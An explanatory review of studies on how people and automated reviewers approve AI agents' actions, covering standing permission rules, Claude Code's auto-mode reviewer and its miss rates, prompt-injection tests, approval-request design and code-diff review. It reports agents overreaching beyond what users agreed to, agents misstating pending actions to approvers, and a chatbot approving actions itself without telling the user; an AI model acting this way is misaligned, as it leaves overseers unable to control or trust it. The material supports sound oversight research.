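Standing rules blocked the least overreach, about 20 percentage points less than requiring approval for every action (95% interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 14 points less than automated sorting, but that difference is less certain and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time. Participants in every group completed nearly all the required actions, so the groups that blocked more overreach were not just refusing more of everything.

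The rules did badly because they mostly postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules people wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "go ahead". The 35 people faced seven overreach actions each, or 245 in all. The "never" rules blocked 31 of these and the "go ahead" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them, so 148 overreach actions ran in total.

People with standing rules blocked less overreach than people who had to approve every action, and the whole shortfall comes from how they answered the prompts. They allowed 133 of the 199 overreaching actions they saw (67%), while people who had to approve every action allowed 40%. At that lower rate, the group with rules would have allowed about 80 and blocked 61% of the overreach overall, about the same as the other group. They may have assumed that anything reaching them had already passed a check,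 or felt that writing the rules had dealt with the danger, but the experiment can't show whether either explanation is right.

People's earlier intentions did not reliably predict their answers. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked everyone how the assistant should handle similar actions. In the standing-rules group, 56 overreach prompts concerned something the participant had said the assistant should never do, and participants approved 24 of them. The private-data rule was the clearest missed opportunity. None of the day's tasks required private data, so choosing "never" would not have blocked any of them, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They did not know in advance what the tasks would be.

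The second group's results are also a little surprising. Its model never refused anything and only removed eight harmless prompts, so seven of the ten remaining prompts were overreach, compared with seven of 18 for those who approved everything. People in the second group caught slightly less of the overreach, though the difference could be chance. Research on rare targets suggests they should have caught more. Removing harmless prompts saved people some trouble but evidently did not make them better judges of the rest.

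The experiment was short and simulated, and participants risked no real money or messages. Yan also added people to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended. Among the people assigned at random, the gap between standing rules and approving everything was even larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had standing rules. Across all three groups, people approved 371 of the 791 overreach actions (47%), so the statement in *Let the Agent Do It?* that they approved most of them is true only for the standing-rules group.

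### What users allow and refuse in practice

Developers using real agents write much looser rules. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule that allows shell commands. It says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, which allows every command beginning with "python". Python can delete files, send data and start other programs, so an agent with this permission can do almost anything by writing a short script. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Trębacz and colleagues found the same python rule among a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

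Unlike Yan's participants, these users committed themselves in advance, but probably to far more than they meant to. Auto mode ignores rules this broad because they would keep the riskiest commands from ever reaching the reviewer.

Claude Code can present a plan for a whole task before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan arrives once, at a natural pause, and describes the work in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. The figures show that the same users will say no when they have a view on the question, which is a good reason to ask them to approve the plan and to leave the routine steps to isolation, undo and automated review. The figures don't show that people catch more danger in plans, because users may reject a plan that is clumsy or because they've changed their mind, and plans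 may have more wrong with them than single commands.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who work in software and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Their answers roughly match the sorting procedure. In the survey, 98.1% said they were more willing to allow read-only actions. About four in five were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment or if its access had clear limits. Two-thirds were less willing to allow something that didn't fit the task. A majority said they would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%), their email or other personal information (58.9%), or administrator rights (56.1%).

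Of the respondents, 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion, but only 23.4% ruled it out entirely. The interviews may help explain this difference, as one developer was wary of deletions but relied on backups and Git to recover from mistakes. The researchers conclude that the kind of action is a poor measure of its risk, since deleting a file that the user can restore is quite different from making a system change that nobody can reverse. They recommend that the prompt state whether and how the action can be undone, and that the system keep its stronger warnings for actions that can't be.

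This seems right, and it has a useful side effect. To tell the user that an action can be undone, the software has to confirm that a copy exists, and if one does, it often doesn't need to ask for approval. But the recommendation is based on what people said about their own decisions, and the study didn't test a prompt that showed reversibility. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, and a fifth said they approved them by default.

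Yan proposes that after a user approves several messages to the same recipient, the system could offer a standing rule for that recipient. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against learning rules from past approvals, because repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Asking the user to confirm the new rule helps only if they read that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

### How well automated reviewers perform

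Claude Code has started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In this mode, a language model reviews the agent's proposed actions alongside the user's messages. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer because they could persuade it to make a bad decision, and hides files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions. A quick first check, which is biased towards blocking, looks at each action, and a slower second check reconsiders any that the first one flags.

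In March 2026, Anthropic reported that this reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach and blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first check alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to cut false alarms by about 95%.

Even so, most blocks are probably mistakes. If one action in a thousand is overreach, then out of 10,000 actions the reviewer will block about eight bad ones and 40 good ones. These mistakes are tolerable with an automated reviewer because a blocked action goes back to the agent, which usually finds another way to do the work without interrupting anyone.

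In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user's request to "clean up the PR", for example, did not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. The user can say whether they agreed to an action, which a reviewer can only guess.

The second result comes from the test of 1,053 paid testers described earlier. The reviewer judged the same dangerous commands and blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the reviewer blocked 800 commands the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. The testers refused 143 commands in all, so both caught 137 (143 − 6, which matches 937 − 800). Neither caught the remaining 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

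| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table shows that testers were more likely to miss a command if the reviewer had also missed it, so a person adds less as a second filter than their overall catch rate suggests. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked, but only six of the 116 that it missed, or about 5%. If the two failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of those 116. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, assuming that the 1,053 cases are independent of one another. Some commands presumably look harmless to any person or model that reads only the text.

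Putting these testers behind the reviewer would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The August article doesn't report how many ordinary actions the reviewer blocked in the same test, which readers would need to know to judge the 89%. The 89% also isn't evidence that the reviewer has improved since March, because a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than an agent overstepping a vague request.

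Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't measure how much harm each mode allows. Suppose each mode had 63 harmful sessions, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The percentages would still be 6.3% and 2.4%, with no difference in harm. This could happen if the systems tend to flag sessions in which auto mode's reviewer has blocked something.

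Users had also chosen their own mode. Developers who work on production systems may prefer manual approval, and their mistakes do more damage whatever mode they use. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The same test is more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, which cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

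OpenAI's own figures resemble Anthropic's. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's automated reviewer refused 90.3% of invented overreach cases and approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox. In their illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted a user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven, and the agent found a safer route in four of the seven, which left three interruptions. Sandboxing and automated review together removed nearly all the prompts, most of them through the sandbox. The researchers also say that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee.

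### Independent tests of automated review

Tests by outsiders have found a higher miss rate than the 17% that Anthropic reported. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target or the level of risk was not. They examined 253 actions that changed something and found that auto mode missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped. Much of the difference comes from file edits inside the project, which auto mode doesn't review.

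The two figures describe different things. This test used deliberately ambiguous prompts, so 81% is not an estimate of what auto mode misses in ordinary use. Leaving edits unreviewed is reasonable if the user can reverse them, but not if an edit takes effect elsewhere before anyone looks at it, for example because the file holds live settings.

Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with Caper and five other systems. They replaced Anthropic's reviewing model with one from OpenAI and used a Chinese model as the agent, so the results apply more to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic sells. On 682 tasks in which a normal request could lead to harm, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode. On 102 tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a tool the user had asked the agent to run, the figures were 71.6% and 62.7%. When they replaced auto mode's reviewer with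 Caper and kept everything else the same, harm fell to 10.0% on the first set of tasks and 6.9% on the second.

Making the reviewer stricter would not have closed that gap. Each of the 102 tasks had a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Without the report of what the command had done, Caper's reviewer also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. With the report, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. The researchers designed both Caper and this set of tasks, and they ran each task only once. None of the tasks included an attacker who knew about Caper and could, for example, write a tool that does no harm until the snapshot is gone. The comparison with the twins is still convincing, because a reviewer that sees only the text cannot tell the two apart.

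The same reasoning applies to human approvers. If a person can't tell a dangerous command from a similar harmless one on the screen, sending the command to that person instead of a model achieves nothing.

### When to keep a person

The makers of these reviewers still want people to approve some actions. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and Wu and colleagues say the same of Caper. Some of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. One at the payroll company Gusto uses auto mode for most tasks but checks each action by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

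The best argument for this practice is that the reviewer's typical mistake in March was misjudging what the user had agreed to, which the user knows best. A second argument is that a careful person who sees three requests a week may judge them better than a tester on their fiftieth prompt. That is plausible, but none of these studies measured how well such a person does.

The figures from the August test show how harmful a bad action would have to be for an ordinary prompt to be worth the approver's time. In the earlier example, one request in a thousand is bad and an answer takes ten seconds. If the prompt comes after a reviewer that misses 11% of bad requests, and the approver catches 5% of those, the prompt breaks even only when a bad action would do damage equal to about 490 hours of work, or some twelve working weeks. Dropping a customer database or wiring a large sum to the wrong account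 could easily do more damage than that, but few of an agent's other actions could.

Better information would lower that threshold considerably. If an approver caught half of the reviewer's misses, a ten-second prompt would be justified once the potential damage reached about 50 hours. Where the damage might reach 490 hours, spending nearly two minutes on each request would be justified. For the branch clean-up, that is enough time to read a list of the branches and their owners, if the prompt includes one.

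## What to show in an approval request

In the example by Hossain and colleagues described earlier, the request to email `report.csv` to an outside auditor looks harmless on its own. To see why it should be refused, the approver needs to know that the user allowed only summary totals, that the agent selected raw rows from the invoices, and that it wrote those rows to `report.csv`. No single fact is alarming, since an agent has to read raw rows to add them up, for instance. The approver can see the problem only by connecting the rows to the file and the file to the restriction.

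Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. In a local violation, the problem is visible in the request itself, as when an agent asks to email someone the user has ruled out. Printing the recipient in bold would help with that, but here it would draw attention to the auditor's address, which is correct.

The details people look at don't help much either. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents said they check the file named in a permission request, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Someone who checks the file name here learns only that the file is a report.

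### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the missing facts help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on 12 requests about email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half the requests broke the user's restrictions, and two-thirds of those violations were cumulative.

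The bare prompt gave a short description of the action. The exact-arguments prompt added details such as the precise file and recipient. The full log added the user's original instruction and every earlier event in time order.

The linked view contained the same facts as the full log, but it put the user's instruction at the top, highlighted the events relevant to the request, and showed their combined effect just above the buttons. For the invoices, it showed that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It did not label this a violation, so participants still had to decide whether it was one.

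| | Bare prompt | Exact arguments | Full log | Linked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload score (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points between the bare prompt and the linked view. Of that drop, 22.5 points came from the added information in the full log. The paper gives no confidence interval for the 22.5-point drop, but a rough calculation that treats all the decisions as independent gives a range of 10 to 35 points. The true interval is wider because each person made several decisions, but it probably still excludes zero.

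Better organisation accounts for the other 8.3 points, or 29 unsafe approvals out of 120 instead of 39. After adjustment for differences between people, scenarios and the order of requests, the estimated drop is 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 19.7 to a rise of 3.8. The linked view could have helped a great deal or not at all. The evidence that it saved time is slightly stronger. Decisions took about five seconds less than with the full log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero.

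The full log introduced both the user's instruction and the history, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The volunteers were judging requests against somebody else's instruction, which the bare prompt and the exact-arguments prompt did not display. A user who typed "totals only" ten minutes ago would probably gain less from seeing it again.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 requests whether they saw the full log or the linked view. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to show how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram of its path or a step-by-step derivation.

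Even with the bare prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests, while the testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. But reviewing requests was the volunteers' only task, and half the requests were bad, so suspicion was often justified. They also made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, so the study can't show whether people would still read the linked view on the hundredth request. The researchers did not preregister their analysis (commit to it publicly beforehand), and they describe it as exploratory.

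The even split also obscures the problem of refusing good requests. Suppose the rates for the linked view held when only one request in 100 was bad. Out of 1,000 requests, approvers would catch seven or eight of the ten bad ones and refuse about 140 of the 990 good ones. With so many wrong refusals, approvers would soon start approving requests they were unsure about, and would probably miss more of the bad ones as a result.

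### Why a reasonable-looking process misleads

If history helps, one option is to show the approver everything the agent did. Agents already produce a trace, a running record of their steps and the reasons they give for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research of how well people find errors with such traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, who used Magentic-UI, a program whose agent operates a web browser and runs code.

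In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in while it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed this, but none of them worked out the right answer.

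The agent's process in such a case seems sensible. It looks for the prices, multiplies the daily ones by four visits, and subtracts. In one step, however, it wrongly uses an estimate instead of a fact, and a summary of the steps would leave this out. The invoice workflow has the same problem, since "read the invoices, prepare a report, send it to the auditor" describes both what the user wanted and what the user had forbidden.

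A process that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones come with such a process. Seeing one should raise someone's confidence in an answer from 50% to only about 51%. In the second study, participants who accepted wrong answers raised their confidence much more. One of them explained, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable."

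That study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants caught 9 of 23 wrong answers (39%) with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 (52%) with a short text linked to screenshots, and 15 (65%) with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. This order fits the idea that focusing on the process makes errors harder to notice. But the numbers are small, and each format came with different questions, so some formats may have had easier ones. People also took the longest with the list of requirements and assumptions.

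In the third study, the researchers combined the best features into one display and tested it on 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display, which marked every requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new one, a gain the researchers do not consider meaningful.

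The published averages imply that participants caught no more wrong answers with the new display than with the ordinary trace (13 of 24 in each case). The difference in accuracy comes entirely from two right answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary trace.

When people found an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display instead of 271. They were also more confident in their mistake when they missed an error, rating their confidence 4.82 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.64. Both differences are uncertain because the study was small, and the interval for the increase in confidence only just excludes zero.

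The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers prepared the display by hand and followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a tick. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere, although an answer can be wrong despite correct arithmetic if it uses an invented price.

An independent study, *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), examined 96 runs of web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Its system picks out the web pages the agent relied on, restores the filters and searches it used, and highlights the relevant passages. A test with 14 people compared this system with the full trace and ordinary links. With the system, the average time for correctly completed tasks fell from 168 to 130 seconds, and confidence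 across all tasks also rose, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of seven.

Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 82.1%, which could easily be chance. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the new system and 17 of 28 with the old one. Some participants checked that the agent had taken the steps they expected, but not whether it had taken them correctly. In one of the wrong answers, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit.

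Better evidence need not produce false confidence. Hossain and colleagues asked participants how sure they were and graded the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers "50%" scores 0.25. The score improved from 0.210 with the bare prompt to 0.143 with the linked view. One likely reason is that every statement in the linked view was true, while Microsoft's ticks sometimes repeated the agent's mistakes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues showed people real web pages and confidence still rose without a clear matching rise in accuracy.

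A tick can mislead people even when they have been told its limits. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people used a coding agent to write short Python functions, some of which contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants missed 43 of 71 such defects. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

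### A specimen request

The following specimen applies these results to the invoice request. The addresses, file sizes and step numbers are invented.

| Part of the request | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| User's restriction | Not shown | You wrote: "Send the auditor summary totals only." |
| Exact action | Send report.csv to the auditor | Email `report.csv` (412 rows, 38 KB) to j.ortiz@auditor.example, with no other recipients |
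| Expected effect | Not shown | The auditor will receive 412 individual invoice rows, with supplier names and bank details. |
| Reversibility | Not shown | Permanent. Nobody can recall the file once it has left the company. |
| Supporting evidence | Not shown | Step 3: selected 412 rows from `invoices.xlsx`. Step 4: wrote them to `report.csv`. (Links open each step and the file.) |
| Known gaps | Not shown | The log does not record why the agent chose rows instead of totals. |
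| Possible answers | Allow; deny | Send it; don't send this file; don't send the auditor invoice rows in any form |

The "before" column is close to the bare prompt in the experiment. Most of the "after" column follows the principles behind the linked view: restate the user's intent, show the exact action, state the combined effect and let the approver check every claim. The restriction appears in the user's own words because a paraphrase could lose the word "only". The harness should take the other entries from its own records, since Kodathala and colleagues cite reports of agents misstating pending actions to their approvers.

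The expected effect differs from the one in the experiment, which was that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. That would also be true of a proper file of totals, because totals are sums of those rows. The tracking software behind the linked view is designed to record everything that went into a file, whether or not the agent copied it. So the approver needs to know what the file contains as well as where its contents came from. A program can easily count the file's rows and list its columns.

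The effect line describes what will happen, without a verdict such as "safe" or "meets requirements". Given the Microsoft results, designers should be wary of putting a green tick near the buttons, especially one based on the agent's account of its own work.

The line on reversibility follows the recommendation in *Let the Agent Do It?*. For a file deletion, the line should also include how to recover the file, such as "restore from the copy saved at 14:05". None of the experiments tested such a line, so its effect on decisions is unknown.

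The line on known gaps is harder to write. A general warning that the record may be incomplete would probably do little good, since participants in the coding experiment received one and were confident anyway. The line should name the missing fact and appear with the request it concerns. For example, if the harness could not record what a spreadsheet program did between steps 3 and 4, the line should read "Nobody has confirmed where the rows came from." The line can only list gaps the software can detect, and some important facts will not appear in any interface.

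*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that users be able to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. If the user only forbids sending the file, the agent might reasonably paste the same rows into the body of an email. Some of Microsoft's participants also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for approval, so a comment box would be useful.

### When the software could decide by itself

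Software that can fill in the "after" column already has most of the information it needs to decide whether to approve a request. Hossain and colleagues tested their tracking software without human approvers on 120 requests that broke a restriction and 120 that did not. It flagged 107 of the bad requests (89.2%) and five of the good ones (4.2%). People who used the linked view refused 75.8% of bad requests and 14.2% of good ones. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no reason to think that people add much when the restriction is precise and the record is complete.

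The researchers then let the software block actions. In 120 runs where an attacker had planted instructions, blocking reduced the number in which one agent carried out forbidden actions from 52 to 6. The agent finished 100 of 120 ordinary tasks, down from 104. For a second agent, forbidden actions fell from 58 to 7, and it finished four fewer tasks.

In the invoice case, the harness could block the email and tell the agent to send totals, without asking a person. A person is more useful when the software can't determine whether a request is acceptable. Hossain and colleagues' program returns a separate verdict, "unknown", when its record is incomplete, as it did for six of the 120 bad requests. They suggest sending such requests to a person and stating what evidence is missing. The line on known gaps would then give the main reason for asking.

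The software misses some violations, and in those cases the effect line would look normal. Even with a complete record, it missed seven of the 120 bad requests. With part of the record removed, it caught 51 of 80 cumulative violations, down from 69. The volunteers never saw a false or incomplete statement of the effect, so nobody knows whether they would have caught one. Microsoft's participants often failed to catch an agent's error when the display repeated it.

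### The cost of reading

The linked view took a median of 33.2 seconds per decision, about 17 seconds more than the bare prompt. At 100 requests a day, that means roughly 55 minutes of reading instead of 27, and the full log would take 64 minutes. These totals are probably underestimates, because a few slow decisions can raise the total without changing the median, and because they leave out the time spent returning to interrupted work.

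If one request in 1,000 is bad, as assumed earlier, this person would face a bad request about every ten working days. With the linked view, they would stop about 31 more of every 100 bad requests than with the bare prompt, or one extra every six or seven weeks. They would also spend about 15 more hours reading over that time. The linked view is therefore worth showing 100 times a day only if a bad approval typically sets work back by more than 15 hours.

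Even that is optimistic, because it assumes people would read the hundredth request as carefully as the volunteers read their twelve. The linked view's workload score was more than 50% higher than the bare prompt's. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents said they already skim permission requests, and 42.1% said they sometimes skip or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. If half the benefit disappeared in daily use, the break-even damage would double to about 30 hours.

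If isolation, undo and automated review have removed the routine actions and only five requests a day remain, the linked view adds less than a minute and a half of reading a day. The remaining requests are also more likely to be bad. If one in 50 is, the approver does about 46 minutes of extra reading for each additional bad request stopped, which is worthwhile for almost any irreversible action that involves an outsider.

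Commercial products don't always let users arrange this. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but the chatbot sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user, as when it created an email draft. A user with that setting who saw no prompt might reasonably assume that the agent had done nothing that needed approval.

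## Checking a code change from its diff

A diff shows the reviewer exactly what text will change, which most permission prompts don't do. But it shows very little about what will happen when the code runs, so the reviewer has to look for that elsewhere.

### How a diff is made

A diff program compares two versions of a file line by line. It looks for the longest series of lines that appears in both versions in the same order, even if other lines come between them, and treats those lines as unchanged. It marks the remaining lines in the old version as removed and the remaining lines in the new version as added.

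Suppose the old file has the lines A, B, C, D and the new one has A, C, E, D. The longest shared series is A, C, D, so the diff removes B and adds E. If the old file has *m* lines, the new one has *n*, and the longest shared series has *L*, the number of marked lines is

*m* + *n* − 2*L*

To find *L*, a program can work down both files. Let *L*(*i*, *j*) be the length of the longest shared series in the first *i* lines of the old file and the first *j* lines of the new one. If line *i* of the old file is identical to line *j* of the new file, then

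*L*(*i*, *j*) = *L*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + 1

Otherwise *L*(*i*, *j*) is the larger of *L*(*i* − 1, *j*) and *L*(*i*, *j* − 1). Filling in the whole table is slow for long files, so Git's default method, which Eugene Myers devised, takes shortcuts that usually give an equally short diff.

A diff compares two versions of the code as text. An edited line appears as one removal and one addition. If a programmer moves a function without altering it, the whole function normally appears twice, and indenting a block marks every line in it. A reviewer can therefore see hundreds of marked lines that don't affect the program's behaviour, or two that affect it a great deal.

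Review sites group the marked lines by file and surround them with a few unchanged lines for context. GitHub lists the files alphabetically by path. It normally compares the proposed branch with the point where it split from the main code, so the diff omits changes merged into the main code since then. Some sites also collapse large files, and some characters don't show on screen.

### One line in a settings file

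Imagine that an agent proposes this change to a company's backup settings:

```
--- a/config/backups.yaml
+++ b/config/backups.yaml
@@ -11,7 +11,7 @@
   bucket: customer-backups
   region: eu-west
   compress: true
-  retention: 30
+  retention: 3
   schedule: nightly
   encrypt: true
   alerts: on
```

The numbers between the @ signs show that the excerpt covers seven lines, starting at line 11, in both versions. The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. The diff shows that the only difference between the current file and the proposed one is that a 30 becomes a 3.

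A diff that changes a backup setting from 30 to 3 doesn't show what the change will do. Most people would guess that the company will now keep backups for three days instead of 30, and they may be right. But the number could also mean weeks or copies, or the change may do nothing because no program has read the setting for years. The diff would be the same in each case, so even a reviewer who isn't tired couldn't tell which is true by rereading it.

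| What the diff leaves open | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| Is the unit days, weeks or copies? | The code that reads the setting |
| Which programs use it? | A search for its name in every repository whose programs load this file |
| Does another setting override it? | The value the clean-up program reports after loading all its settings |
| Will deletion start tonight? | The program's schedule, and whether it rereads the file before each run |
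| Which backups will go? | A dry run with the new value against the real list of backups |
| Can anyone restore them? | A trial restore of a deleted backup |
| Did anyone want this? | The request, in the requester's own words |

The best place to start is with the callers, the pieces of code that use the setting. A search might turn up this line:

`cutoff = now - timedelta(days=settings.retention)`

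The program calculates a date by subtracting the setting, in days, from the current date. If it deletes everything older than that date, the unit is days, at least for this program. A search for the setting's name could still miss a program in another repository, or one that builds the name as it runs.

A good test would set retention to 3, create backups that are two, four and 31 days old, and check that only the two-day-old backup survives. That would confirm that retention is measured in days and that older backups are deleted. A green tick beside the pull request is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that the existing tests passed. If those tests set their own retention value, they will pass whether the file contains 30, 3 or 0.

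The dry run is the most informative check, because it runs the clean-up program with the new value but lists the backups it would delete instead of deleting them. If the value is in days and one backup is made each night, the list would include about 27 of the 30 backups of each database. A reviewer can understand the list without knowing the programming language. The list is only trustworthy if the dry run uses the same code to select backups as the real run, and it can go out of date before the real run starts.

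None of this evidence shows whether the company wants to lose those backups. Someone may have asked for lower storage costs, or the agent may have copied a value from a test system. The reviewer has to ask the person who made the request.

### Files at the bottom of the list

Most changes involve several files, and reviewers tend to start with the first one listed. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether file order affects which defects reviewers find. Their 106 participants, 72 of whom were software developers, each reviewed a Java change of five short files, with one defect in the first file and an unrelated one in the last. The researchers swapped those two files for about half the participants. They did not tell any of the participants that there were defects.

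The first defect was in a discount rule. The documentation specified a 10% discount for customers at levels 2 to 4, but the code applied it only to those above level 2. The second defect was a missing `break` statement, which doubled the shipping cost for customers in the UK.

| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
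| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

For the discount rule, the odds of finding the defect were 64% lower when its file came last. Odds are the number of people who found it divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22, or 1.55, to 18/32, or 0.56. A reviewer with a 50% chance of finding a defect has odds of 1. Cutting those odds by 64% leaves 0.36, which is a chance of 0.36 / 1.36, or about 26%. The sample was small, and a rough 95% interval for the reduction in odds runs from 20% to 83%.

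The nine-point difference for the missing `break` could easily be chance (p = 0.346). The researchers suggest that experienced programmers recognise a missing `break` at a glance, whereas finding the discount defect requires comparing the code with its documentation. That is plausible, but both estimates are so uncertain that the effect of order could be the same size for both defects.

Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, but about three-quarters of them said a file's position had not influenced whether they found each defect.

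Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same effect in the history of 182 open-source projects. They traced 756,814 appearances of files in pull requests and checked whether each file needed a bug fix soon afterwards. The share of files needing a fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth position. This is the same direction as in the experiment, but the correlation is very weak, at about 0.02.

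The study is also hard to interpret. The researchers counted a file as buggy if the next pull request to change it included a commit that touched the file and had a word such as "fix" or "error" in its message. By this measure more than half of all files were buggy, and many of the fixes presumably had nothing to do with what the earlier reviewer saw. Only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so the effect of a file's position is also mixed with the effect of the pull request's size. The results are compatible with an order effect but provide little evidence for one. The paper also misquotes the 2022 experiment as finding that defects in the first file were "64% more likely" to be detected, which confuses a fall in odds with a rise in probability.

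*Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and colleagues, 2023) analysed 9,475 code reviews of the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA and found that files nearer the top also received more comments. The correlation was again weak, at −0.12. Position probably makes reviewers miss some defects that require careful reading, but nobody has a good estimate of how many in everyday work.

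### Planted security flaws

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues planted two security flaws in a code change and asked 150 people to review it. The code revealed sensitive information in an error message and used a weak cryptographic algorithm. Most participants (71%) had at least three years of professional experience.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group received no special instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. The third received the same instruction and had to work through a checklist adapted from OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The fourth received the same instruction and a shorter checklist tailored to this change and its flaws.

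Asking people to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. The paper describes this as an increase in probability. If so, at most one in eight reviewers detected a given flaw without the instruction, since eight times any larger share would exceed 100%. If the figure is instead an odds ratio, which studies of this kind often report, the share without the instruction could be higher. For example, a rise from 25% to 73% is an eightfold increase in odds.

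The checklists did not significantly improve on the instruction, not even the one the researchers wrote with the answers in mind. With fewer than 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. But the instruction was only a few sentences long, and a checklist takes much longer to write and complete.

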